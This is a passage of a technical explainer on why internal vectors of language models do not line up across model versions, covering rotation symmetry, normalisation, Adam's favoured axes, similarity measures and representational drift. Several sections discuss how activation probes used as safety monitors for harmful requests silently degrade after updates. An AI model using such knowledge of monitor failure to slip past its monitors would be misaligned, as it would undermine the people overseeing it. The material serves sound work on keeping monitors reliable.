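# Why internal representations do not line up between versions of a model

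## What a model version is, and what its internal vectors mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Its intermediate results are vectors, which are lists of numbers, often several thousand entries long. Researchers and engineers train small classifiers on these internal vectors to catch harmful requests, or add other vectors to them to change how the model behaves. Search systems store a related kind of vector for each document and find documents by comparing these vectors.

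The meaning of a vector depends on the network that produced it, and developers often retrain and replace their models. A new model can work as well as the old one but represent the same content with different numbers. Tools that rely on the old numbers may fail, sometimes without an error message. The problem has no settled name. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes monitors that go stale, *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) refers to drift between embedding models, and *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) uses the term polymorphism to mean the same function in different internal coordinates.

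### From text to vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this design as a series of additions to one running vector per token. The model first looks up a starting vector x₀ for the token in a table. Each layer then does two things. An attention block brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and an MLP block, a small network of the ordinary kind, works on each token's vector by itself. Both blocks take their input from the running vector through a linear map and add their output back to it, so that after the first layer

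x₁ = x₀ + a₁ + m₁

where a₁ is the output of the attention block and m₁ that of the MLP block. Later layers go on adding in the same way. At the end one more matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. The running total is the residual stream, and most of the tools discussed below take their input from it. Its width varies with the model: Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, work with models whose streams have between 2,048 numbers (Qwen2.5-3B) and 4,096 (Llama-3.1-8B).

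Each number in the vector is a position along one axis, and the set of axes is the basis. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes two traditions of research on what these numbers mean. In one, researchers look for single units that respond to a particular thing, such as grammatical number or sentiment. In the other, they look for directions that run across many units, and have found, for example, a direction that tracks whether a factual statement is true. The dot product w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far a vector x points along a direction w.

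A direction represents truth only because some layers add to it when a statement is true and later layers respond to it. Training set the weights of all these layers together. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Which direction has which role is therefore largely an accident of training, though not entirely, since de Varda and colleagues found that the axes of different models match one another slightly better than randomly rotated axes do.

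### Versions, and the kinds of update between them

A version is one exact set of weights together with the settings that affect the internal vectors. Training changes the weights step by step, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. A single training run therefore yields many versions. The Pythia models, used by McCann and by de Varda and colleagues, have 154 public checkpoints for each model size.

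Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the usual stages of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages for the base model: pretraining proper on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly general text, further training on 100 billion tokens selected for code, mathematics and question answering, and then training on long documents. A base model only continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Post-training for Olmo 3 Think began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Next came preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, many of which a program can check. Olmo 3 Instruct went through similar stages with different data. Olmo 3 RL-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning and preference training,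 so its reinforcement learning started from the base model. A longer run of reinforcement learning later produced Olmo 3.1 Think.

These models all descend from the same base by further training, but a new generation usually does not. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, distinguishes descendants of one base, such as the Base, Math and Instruct models of Qwen2.5, from pairs such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which come from separate pretraining runs. The two cases are likely to differ because further training starts from existing weights and the directions they already use, while a new pretraining run normally starts from random weights. The new generation may also have a wider residual stream, in which case its vectors have more coordinates than the old ones.

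Some updates are much smaller than any of these. Duan studies changes that keep the same architecture and tokenizer, including quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, and LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Both change the internal vectors, so each produces a new version.

Product names don't reliably identify model versions. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a model ID such as claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to one snapshot whose weights and configuration the company does not change, whereas claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the latest dated snapshot. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change while the ID stays the same. Two names can also refer to the same underlying model, as with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched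 in 2026 with different safeguards. Anyone who stores a vector for later use therefore needs to store a version key with it, a label that identifies the exact model version that produced the vector.

### What people store and reuse

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from an internal vector. In the usual linear form it computes a score

s = w·x + b

and raises a flag when s exceeds a threshold t. Its owner stores the direction w, the constant b, the threshold and the number of the layer. Duan's probes, for instance, take the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and test for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or prompts that the model should refuse. Probes appeal to developers because the model has already computed x, so the extra cost is close to nothing. Google has put them into production, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For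 Gemini* (2026) records. The link to one version can be explicit: the detector in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) applies a fixed policy to one specific target model and needs that model's activations, the field's other word for internal vectors.

Steering vectors change the stream rather than read a number from it. The user adds a direction v, replacing x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to average the internal vectors over texts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over texts that do not.

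Single units in a model often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these by rewriting x as a sum of a few directions from a long list, where each direction stands for a feature. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, with nearly all of them at zero, and its decoder adds up the matching directions to rebuild x. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) applies autoencoders with about 32,000 features to GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 numbers. Researchers then attach descriptions to the features, and those descriptions hold only while the encoder receives vectors from the model version it was trained on.

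An embedding model turns a whole document or image into one vector. An embedding index stores these vectors, possibly billions of them, so that a search program can quickly find the ones nearest to a query. If a company upgrades the embedding model, query vectors will be in the new model's coordinates while the stored vectors are still in the old model's. The standard remedy, as Vejendla describes it, is to encode the entire collection again and rebuild the index, which takes a great deal of computing time.

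Sweeney lists even more objects with the same dependence, including LoRA updates, the saved state of the optimizer and published lists of important neurons.

### A probe in two dimensions

Suppose a version represents each text with two numbers. The first is 2 for a harmful request and −2 for a harmless one. The second is 1 for French and −1 for English. A probe for harm uses only the first number, so its weights are w = (1, 0) and it returns 2 or −2.

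Now an update turns the whole space by an angle θ. A text that had the vector (x₁, x₂) gets

(x₁ cos θ − x₂ sin θ, x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ)

and the frozen probe, which still reads the first axis, returns x₁ cos θ − x₂ sin θ. Leave the language term aside for a moment. The signal for a harmful request has shrunk from 2 to 2 cos θ. That is 1.73 at 30 degrees, 1 at 60 degrees and zero at 90. Beyond 90 degrees the sign flips, and the probe scores harmful requests below harmless ones.

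The language term adds to the error, because it grows as the harm term shrinks. At 90 degrees the probe returns −x₂, so it detects English instead of harm.

Yet the update has destroyed no information, and the distance between any two texts is unchanged. At 90 degrees the harm signal is on the second axis at full strength, and for any θ a probe with w = (cos θ, sin θ) again returns exactly 2 and −2. If the later layers have rotated in the same way, the model's answers are also unchanged, so nobody who looks only at the answers would notice the update.

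In a space with thousands of dimensions, unlike in two, a random turn is usually close to 90 degrees, because almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 1/64 for a stream of 4,096 numbers.

### Same coordinates, same geometry, same information

Saying that two versions "have the same representations" can mean several things. Here, f(t) is the vector that the old version gives to a text t, and g(t) is the new version's vector for the same text.

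In the strictest sense, representations line up when g(t) ≈ f(t) in every coordinate. A frozen probe with its old threshold depends on this, at least along the direction it reads, and so does an old steering vector.

The versions may instead have the same geometry, meaning that a single rotation Q gives g(t) ≈ Q f(t) for every text t. In the two-dimensional example, the geometry is the same at every angle, but the coordinates are the same only at an angle of zero. Old tools fail on the new vectors, but anyone who can estimate Q can convert the vectors and keep using those tools. A looser variant allows any invertible linear map instead of a rotation, and such a map can stretch the space. For example, if a query is at (0, 0) and two documents are at (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first document is nearer. Stretching the first axis threefold moves the first document to (3, 0), so the second is now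 nearer and a search returns a different result.

The weakest meaning is that the information is the same. Anything one could work out from f(t) can still be worked out from g(t), even if that requires training a new probe on new labelled examples.

If two versions of a model have the same coordinates, they have the same geometry, and if they have the same geometry, they contain the same information. The reverse is not true, since versions can contain the same information in different geometries, or have the same geometry in different coordinates. When Duan fine-tuned models, frozen probes often lost accuracy, but probes retrained on the updated vectors recovered most of the loss, which shows that the information was still there in different coordinates. Bakker and Louizos tried to avoid coordinates by describing each text through its angles to a fixed set of anchor texts, which rotation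 does not change. Probes built on these angles often worked on other models. In some cases they failed even though a probe trained directly on the target model could still read the property well, so the information was present but the geometry did not match closely enough. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped representing something, and retraining a probe successfully is no evidence that the old one still works.

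### Measures

Cosine similarity compares two directions. With ‖u‖ for the length of u,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change it, so a rotation preserves the similarities between documents within one version. But the cosine between an old version's vector and a new version's vector tests only whether the coordinates have stayed the same.

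The Procrustes map is the rotation that brings the new version's vectors as close as possible to the old version's. To compute it, one runs the same texts, which need no labels, through both versions and puts the old vectors in the columns of a matrix A and the new ones in the columns of B. The map is the matrix R that minimises ‖A − RB‖, the square root of the summed squared differences, subject to RᵀR = I, which makes R a rotation. Vejendla gives the standard solution, which is to factor ABᵀ into UΣVᵀ by singular value decomposition, splitting it into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and set R = UVᵀ. If the new vectors are an exact rotation of the old ones, B = QA, and the texts are varied enough for their vectors to span the space, then ABᵀ = AAᵀQᵀ and the formula gives R = Qᵀ, which undoes Q.

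To ask whether two versions share a geometry without fitting a map, researchers often use linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced as a measure for comparing networks. Now each text is a row, X holds the old vectors and Y the new ones, and each column has had its mean subtracted:

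CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which are tables of dot products between every pair of texts. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between two such tables. Rotating the vectors replaces X by XQ, but the table XQQᵀXᵀ is still XXᵀ because QQᵀ = I, so the score doesn't change. In the two-dimensional example, CKA is 1 at every angle, including the one at which the probe has stopped working. CKA is also unaffected by an overall change of scale and, because the means are subtracted, by any constant offset. A high CKA therefore supports the claim that two versions have the same geometry, but doesn't test whether they have the same coordinates.

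For the looser relation, one can regress X on Y and report the share of X that the best linear map recovers, R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖², with the minimum over all matrices B. Kornblith and colleagues warn against similarity measures that are unchanged by any invertible linear map. They proved that such a measure cannot tell two representations apart when each has as many independent dimensions as there are examples. The regression has a similar problem. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 texts, a linear map can usually fit perfectly regardless of what the models have in common, so a fair test has to use texts left out of the fit.

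Explained variance measures how closely a reconstruction matches the data. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) defines it as one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the data. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. A rotation can push the score below zero. Suppose the vectors in the example average to zero, and each text's old vector is used as a guess for its new one. If θ is the angle of rotation, the squared error is 2‖x‖²(1 − cos θ), so the explained variance is 2 cos θ − 1, which is zero at 60 degrees and −1 at 90. McCann found negative scores like these when applying a sparse autoencoder from one model to another that differed only in its random start.

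The remaining measures concern a probe's scores. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. It uses no threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that score above the threshold, and the true-positive rate, or recall, is the same share among positives. Together these two rates are the probe's operating point. Take three harmful and four harmless requests and a threshold of 5:

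| | Harmful | Harmless | AUROC | False positives | True positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 9, 7, 4 | 6, 3, 2, 1 | 11/12 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| All scores plus 4 | 13, 11, 8 | 10, 7, 6, 5 | 11/12 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| All scores minus 4 | 5, 3, 0 | 2, −1, −2, −3 | 11/12 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

In each row, a harmful request outscores a harmless one in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, because adding a constant to every score does not change their order. But the operating point changes from a tolerable one to one that raises an alarm on nearly every request, or on none. An update can cause such a shift by adding the same vector c to every internal vector, which moves each score by w·c.

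Duan reports recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5% alongside AUROC. Evaluators normally compute this recall by choosing a new threshold for each version's scores. When they do, shifting all of a version's scores by a constant doesn't change recall either.

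## Proofs that a model's function does not fix its coordinates

In the two-dimensional probe example, an update rotated every internal vector without changing the model's answers, provided that the later layers rotated in the same way. Transformers can meet this condition exactly. For every rotation Q of the residual stream, there is a second set of weights that gives the same output on every input and has residual stream Qx wherever the first model has x.

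### The rotation symmetry, step by step

Some of a transformer's matrices read from the residual stream, meaning that they take it as their input. These are the unembedding, the first matrix of each MLP block, and the matrices in each attention block that compute queries, keys and values. (The block compares queries with keys to set how much of each token's value it passes on.) Other matrices write to the stream: the table of starting vectors and the last matrix of each block. Before a block reads, a normalisation step rescales the stream. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use RMSNorm, which in its simplest form divides the vector by the root mean square of its d entries:

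N(x) = x / rms(x), where rms(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

The root mean square of x is its length divided by √d, and a rotation preserves length, so rms(Qx) = rms(x). Therefore N(Qx) = Q N(x), which means that normalising before or after the rotation gives the same vector.

An MLP block turns x into x + W_out σ(W_in N(x)), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each hidden unit separately. To build the second model, replace every starting vector e by Qe, every reading matrix W_in by W_in Qᵀ, and every writing matrix W_out by Q W_out. If a writing matrix comes with a constant offset, rotate the offset too. The second model's stream then starts at Qx, and its first block computes

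Qx + Q W_out σ(W_in Qᵀ N(Qx)) = Qx + Q W_out σ(W_in QᵀQ N(x)) = Q (x + W_out σ(W_in N(x)))

because QᵀQ = I. The hidden units receive exactly the numbers they received before, so the nonlinearity causes no trouble. Attention works the same way: queries, keys and values don't change, so the block mixes tokens in the same proportions, and only its last matrix adds a rotated result to the stream. After every block the second stream is still Q times the first. At the end the unembedding U has become UQᵀ, and UQᵀ N(Qx) = U N(x), so every token gets the same score.

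Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT* and named the property computational invariance. They used it to compress models. Because the stream can be rotated freely, they could align its least important directions with single axes and then delete those axes from every matrix.

A small example is a model with a residual stream of two numbers, one MLP block with a single hidden unit that passes positive values unchanged, and two possible next tokens, A and B. Q is the rotation by about 53 degrees that sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂, 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂).

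| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Stream at the start | (1, 7) | (−5, 5) |
| After dividing by the root mean square, 5 | (0.2, 1.4) | (−1, 1) |
| Weights into the hidden unit | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Value of the hidden unit | 2 | 2 |
| Weights out of the hidden unit | (2, −1) | (2, 1) |
| Stream after the block | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) |
| After dividing by the root mean square, 5 | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) |
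| Unembedding weights for A, and score | (2, 1), 3 | (0.4, 2.2), 3 |
| Unembedding weights for B, and score | (1, −1), 0 | (1.4, 0.2), 0 |

A frozen probe on the first coordinate after the block would return 5 on the original model and −1 on the rotated one.

The algebra assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. To test whether rounding matters, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) multiplied a random rotation into every matrix of a trained model with 200 million parameters (*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*). The test loss was about 3.02, and rotation raised it on average, but by much less than it varies between random seeds.

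RMSNorm also limits this freedom to rotations. Between two linear steps, any invertible map could be cancelled by its inverse. But a map that stretches the space changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so RMSNorm would divide them by the wrong amounts. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the parts of a transformer by how much freedom each leaves. Linear layers allow any invertible map, RMSNorm allows rotations, and a smooth elementwise function such as GELU allows only a reordering of its units. The hidden units of an MLP therefore stay the same except for their order, while the residual stream, where most probes and steering vectors operate, can be rotated freely.

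As in the two-dimensional example, no test of a model's answers can reveal its basis. Nor can any procedure work out the map between two models' coordinates from their behaviour alone. Sweeney gives a short proof. Suppose a procedure used only the two models' functions and returned the correct map. If we replace the second model with a rotated copy, its function stays the same, so the procedure must return the same map, but the correct map has changed. Realigning two versions therefore requires access to their internals.

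### Learned gains and signed permutations

After dividing by the root mean square, real RMSNorm layers also multiply each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. If γ is the vector of gains, the layer computes diag(γ) N(x), where diag(γ) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Gains restrict which rotations are possible. Suppose the small model has gains of 2 and 1. For the rotated copy to match, its normalisation layer would have to multiply by Q diag(γ) Qᵀ, which for the 53-degree rotation is the matrix with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64). The 0.48 entries mix each coordinate into the other, which a layer that stores one gain per coordinate cannot do. The product stays diagonal if Q only reorders the axes, since the gains can be reordered with them. It also stays diagonal if Q flips the sign of an axis, and the gains don't change because the minus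 sign passes through the multiplication.

Signed permutations of the coordinates thus always leave the model's function unchanged, and Sweeney proves that normally no other change of coordinates does. Two coordinates can rotate into each other only if they have equal gains in every normalisation layer that acts on the stream. In five public checkpoints, single layers contained ties among up to 345 coordinates, but no two coordinates were tied in every layer. A stream with d coordinates has 2^d × d! signed permutations, an enormous but finite number, whereas rotations form a continuum.

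LayerNorm, the older normalisation step that GPT-2 and BERT use, leaves even less freedom because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling. For example, (1, 7) has mean 4, so subtracting the mean gives (−3, 3). Flipping the sign of the second coordinate first gives (1, −7), which has mean −3, so the result is (4, −4) instead of the required (−3, −3). Reordering the coordinates doesn't change the mean, and flipping all the signs at once only flips the sign of the mean. For LayerNorm models, Sweeney's theorem therefore allows permutations and one global sign flip.

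Sweeney also checked the theorem numerically on seven models, applying random signed permutations to five (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B-chat, TinyLlama-1.1B and T5-small) and plain permutations to two with LayerNorm (BERT-base and the image model ViT-B/16). No output score changed by more than 0.000128, which is rounding error. Two deliberate violations showed that the check could detect a failure. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which has LayerNorm, changed scores by up to 105.8, and leaving the offsets of writing matrices untransformed in TinyLlama changed them by up to 10.1.

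These restrictions apply only while the gains remain separate numbers in the normalisation layer. The next step is multiplication by a matrix W_in, and W_in (diag(γ) N(x)) = (W_in diag(γ)) N(x). Multiplying the gains into that matrix and setting every gain in the layer to 1 therefore gives the same model. In the example, input weights of (3, 1) with gains of 2 and 1 become (6, 1), and the hidden unit receives 2.6 either way. The normalisation step is now just N(x), which commutes with every rotation. Rotating (6, 1) gives (2.8, 5.4), whose dot product with the rotated stream (−1, 1) is again 2.6.

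Ashkboos and colleagues fold LayerNorm in a similar way. Subtracting the mean is a linear map, so they multiply it into the preceding writing matrices and the token table, which turns a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model with the same outputs. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies both folding and rotation to Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. A few coordinates in these models have values so large that rounding everything to 4 bits ruins the precision of the rest. Rotation spreads the large values over all coordinates without changing the output, so rounding then does little damage.

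The folded and rotated network is still an ordinary RMSNorm transformer, with every gain equal to 1, so the function does not fix the rotation even in the usual architecture. Models that use a single matrix as both token table and unembedding must first store the two separately, because folding the last gains into the unembedding makes them differ. Sweeney's restriction to signed permutations matters to people who need single coordinates to stay identifiable after the change, for instance because they have published a list of important neurons. A dense rotation would turn a list of ten coordinates into ten directions that each involve every coordinate.

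### Why separate runs should end in different bases

The proofs so far show only that equivalent models exist. A symmetry argument also compares how likely training is to reach each one. If the starting weights, the loss and the update rule do not favour any direction, a run is as likely to end at any rotated copy of a model as at the model itself.

Training starts from random weights. If each weight is drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the probability density of a whole matrix depends only on the sum of its squared entries. Rotation preserves that sum, so a rotated starting matrix is exactly as likely as the original. *Do Words Matter?* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, applies the same argument to a small trained matrix in an appendix, and points out that uniform draws from an interval don't quite have this property. Uniform draws fill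 a box, and rotating the box moves its corners.

The loss must also be the same for weights θ and their rotated copy Qθ. Computational invariance guarantees this for a model that uses RMSNorm without learned gains. Learned gains weaken the guarantee. They usually all start at 1, which still allows every rotation, but once training makes them unequal, the rotated copy would need a gain matrix with off-diagonal entries, which the layer cannot store.

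Finally, the update rule must commute with rotation, so that rotating and then taking a training step gives the same weights as taking the step and then rotating. Plain gradient descent does this. If L(Qθ) = L(θ) for all θ, the gradient at the rotated point is the rotated gradient, ∇L(Qθ) = Q∇L(θ). With step size η, one step from Qθ then leads to

Qθ − η∇L(Qθ) = Q(θ − η∇L(θ))

which is the rotated copy of where the original run went. The same holds at every later step if both runs see the same data in the same order. Momentum, which adds up past gradients, preserves the property. So does weight decay, which shrinks all weights by the same factor.

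Together the premises imply that the start Qθ₀ is as likely as θ₀ and leads to the rotated outcome. Each outcome is therefore as likely as any of its rotated copies. Two runs with independent starts have no preferred orientation relative to each other, and after a random rotation in so many dimensions, a probe from one run should extract almost nothing useful from the other. The rotations that McCann measured between separately trained models fit this pattern. A developer can break the pattern by giving both runs some of the same weights, such as a frozen token table, because shared weights fix part of the basis.

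The argument applies to rotations of the stream but not to every change that preserves the function. After some other changes, two versions can agree on every input and still respond differently to the same further training. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) studies one such change inside the attention block. Doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every product of a query with a key the same. A simple example is a model with two weights, a and b, that outputs only their product and has loss (ab)²/2. Starting weights of (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both give an output of 1. After one step of gradient descent with step size 0.1, the first model is at (0.9, 0.9) and outputs 0.81, while the second is at (1.95, 0.3) and outputs 0.585. Larger weights get smaller gradients here, but they would need larger updates for the two models to stay equivalent. Kim proves that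 no standard optimiser avoids the problem when both runs use the same step size. In one experiment, Kim rescaled such pairs of matrices in a saved model with 123.8 million parameters and resumed training. The validation loss at the restart barely changed, but the final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 3.78 higher than without the rescaling.

### Where Adam breaks the argument

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Both optimizers keep two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. Each step moves the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. On the first step, this ratio reduces to the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount.

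This rule depends on the axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Ignoring the step size and the minus sign, Adam's first step is (1, 1). Rotating the problem by the same 53 degrees as before changes the gradient to (−1.4, 4.8) and Adam's first step to (−1, 1). If Adam commuted with the rotation, the step would instead be (−0.2, 1.4), which is (1, 1) rotated.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves more generally that no update rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each gradient entry separately can commute with all rotations. Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor therefore do not. Gradient descent, Shampoo and Muon do, the last two because they treat each gradient as a whole matrix.

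Singh also measured the effect with pairs of small transformers that learned addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair started with the same function, but one had a random rotation multiplied into the query and key matrices of each attention head, where it cancels. Both then trained on the same data in the same order. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), they remained equivalent apart from rounding error. Under Adam, their outputs differed after a single step, by four orders of magnitude more than those of a control pair whose weights differed by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. At the end of training, the product of the query and key matrices, which the rotation leaves unchanged, differed by 56% between the two models. This symmetry is internal to attention heads, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure its effect on the residual stream.

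Elhage and colleagues found evidence that the residual stream has a preferred basis. Without one, each feature would point in a random direction and contribute a little to every coordinate, so the coordinates of one token's vector would look like draws from a Gaussian distribution. They tested this with kurtosis, which is the mean fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the mean squared deviation. Kurtosis is 3 for Gaussian draws and about d for a vector with all its length on one of d axes. In their model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, the kurtosis was far above 3, and a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates with extreme values. After a random rotation of the same vectors, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3, so the extreme values lie along the original axes.

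Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the extremes. A model trained with RMSNorm and a single gain for all coordinates had extremes at least as strong, so neither per-coordinate gains nor subtracting the mean was needed to produce them. To test whether rounding error was the cause, since number formats round each coordinate separately, they trained a model from scratch with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. The stream's kurtosis fell to 3, but the vectors that the layers received after the rotation had about the same heavy tails as before. When every layer had its own rotation, the tails nearly vanished in those vectors too. Both models performed as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer does not need favoured axes to work. The extremes had appeared in the basis in which the program stores the weights, which is also the basis in which Adam averages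 its gradients. They attributed the extremes to Adam only tentatively, because they had not trained with any other optimizer.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained GPT-2-style models with several optimisers and found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with SGD. But the SGD model learned more slowly and ended with the worst predictions, so it might not have got far enough in training to develop extremes. Kaul and colleagues therefore built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients by random orthogonal matrices, runs Adam in the rotated basis and rotates the step back. Models trained this way predicted as well as those trained with Adam and had almost no extreme coordinates. This is strong evidence that Adam's per-weight averages, and the basis in which it keeps them, determine the axes.

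It is less clear whether Adam is the only source. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of trained language models, traces extreme coordinates at the input of the first attention block to the learned gains of the normalisation layer. But these gains can't be necessary for extreme coordinates, because in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), models with 130 million parameters developed a large kurtosis under every type of normalisation, and the highest value occurred with a type that has no trainable gains.

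*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) raises a different objection, that the extreme values serve a function. One very large coordinate raises the root mean square, so RMSNorm shrinks all the others, and a model can use this to control their scale. Removing the extreme values without a substitute made the models worse. The two accounts are compatible. A model may well benefit from having a large component somewhere in the stream, but RMSNorm depends only on the vector's length, so it would respond equally to a large component in any direction. Adam would then explain why the component lies along an axis.

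Newer optimisers only partly restore the symmetry. Muon commutes with rotations, but Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) note in *ARO* that developers who use such matrix-based methods commonly update the token table and the output matrix with Adam-style methods. The token table writes directly to the residual stream and the output matrix reads directly from it, so part of the preference for axes can enter through them.

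### Favoured axes with different numbers

Adam gives a model's axes a special role, but it doesn't settle which axis gets which content, so it doesn't give separately trained models a common basis. Swapping the two coordinates of the earlier gradient (3, 4) and flipping the sign of the new first one gives (−4, 3). Adam steps along (1, 1) for the original gradient and (−1, 1) for the new one, and the same swap and flip turns the first step into the second. This happens because squaring removes signs, and reordering the weights reorders their averages in the same way. Sweeney shows that AdamW commutes with signed permutations for this reason, and that among rotations these are the only ones with which it always commutes.

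The equal-likelihood argument therefore still holds for signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and flip their signs, and its premises hold better in practice in this reduced form. A uniform starting distribution works as well as a Gaussian one, because reordering and flipping the axes of a box centred on zero gives the same box. Learned gains don't break the symmetry either, since they all start equal and can be reordered with their coordinates. For an RMSNorm model trained with AdamW, every signed permutation of an outcome is as likely as the outcome itself. If one run puts an extreme value on coordinate 17, an independent run is equally likely to put its counterpart on any coordinate, with either sign. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates, the chance that both the coordinate and the sign match is 1 in 8,192.

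A stored direction is thus no safer to reuse in a separately trained model than it would be without Adam. But realignment may be easier, because if the axes of two runs correspond, one only has to match coordinates and allow for sign flips, which is a much smaller search than one over all rotations. In real models, de Varda and colleagues found a match only slightly better than for random rotations, which suggests that axes carry a small part of the common structure.

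### From equivalent solutions to actual training

The theorems compare a model with a copy made by rotating its weights. Two naturally trained models never compute exactly the same function, so, as Sweeney points out, no theorem guarantees that a signed permutation relates them. The same caution applies to rotations. The equal-likelihood argument doesn't provide this guarantee either. It implies that a run's orientation is random, but not that two runs learn the same geometry.

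The proofs also don't show that training moves a model from one equivalent solution to another. A stream with d coordinates can rotate in d(d − 1)/2 independent ways, about 8.4 million for d = 4,096, and with the gains folded in, the loss is constant along all of them. The gradient has no component in these directions, so the loss itself never causes a model to rotate. Other features of training might, and researchers use models of representational drift to study which ones do. The equal-likelihood argument doesn't apply to a fine-tuned model, because the model starts in its parent's basis, and how far it rotates from there depends on the training.

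## Models of how representations drift while behaviour stays the same

### Drift in animal brains

Neuroscientists read brain activity with decoders, which do the same job as probes. A decoder might estimate a mouse's position in a maze from the activity of a few hundred neurons. When new imaging methods let researchers follow the same neurons for weeks or months, they found that in many brain areas a neuron's response to the same stimulus changes over time, contrary to what they had long assumed. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes a study by Driscoll and colleagues as a landmark. They recorded from the parietal cortex of mice that already ran a T-shaped maze almost without error. The mice kept performing well, but the places in the maze where individual neurons responded gradually shifted. Decoders trained on one day's recordings became less accurate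 as more days passed.

*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines representational drift as a lasting change in how a network represents a task without a change in performance on that task. If performance rises or falls, the change counts as learning or forgetting. Drift also differs from noise. Neurons respond a little differently from trial to trial because of attention, excitability or chance in transmitter release, but these responses fluctuate around a fixed average. To tell drift from noise, researchers can compare recordings made at increasing intervals. The similarity between recordings soon levels off if there is only noise, but keeps falling if there is drift.

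Some neural codes hardly drift. Bats on fixed flight routes, for example, keep very stable spatial responses. Experience can either reduce or increase drift. According to *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* (2024), daily exposure to an odour halves the drift of its representation in the olfactory cortex, but studies of the hippocampus found that experience makes representations less stable. Drift also doesn't have to harm a decoder. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020) discusses the proposal that neurons drift mainly in directions that other brain areas do not read. Similarly, a frozen probe would keep working if a model's vectors changed only in directions perpendicular to the probe's direction w.

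### A surface of equivalent solutions

Artificial networks can drift because many settings of their weights do the task equally well. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is enough to show this. It computes a hidden vector h = Ux and an output Wh, with no nonlinear function, and its task is to reproduce x. Training minimises half the squared error plus weight decay, here a penalty of γ/2 times the sum of all squared weights. If the two inputs are independent with variance 1, the best weights are

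U = √(1 − γ) R and W = √(1 − γ) Rᵀ

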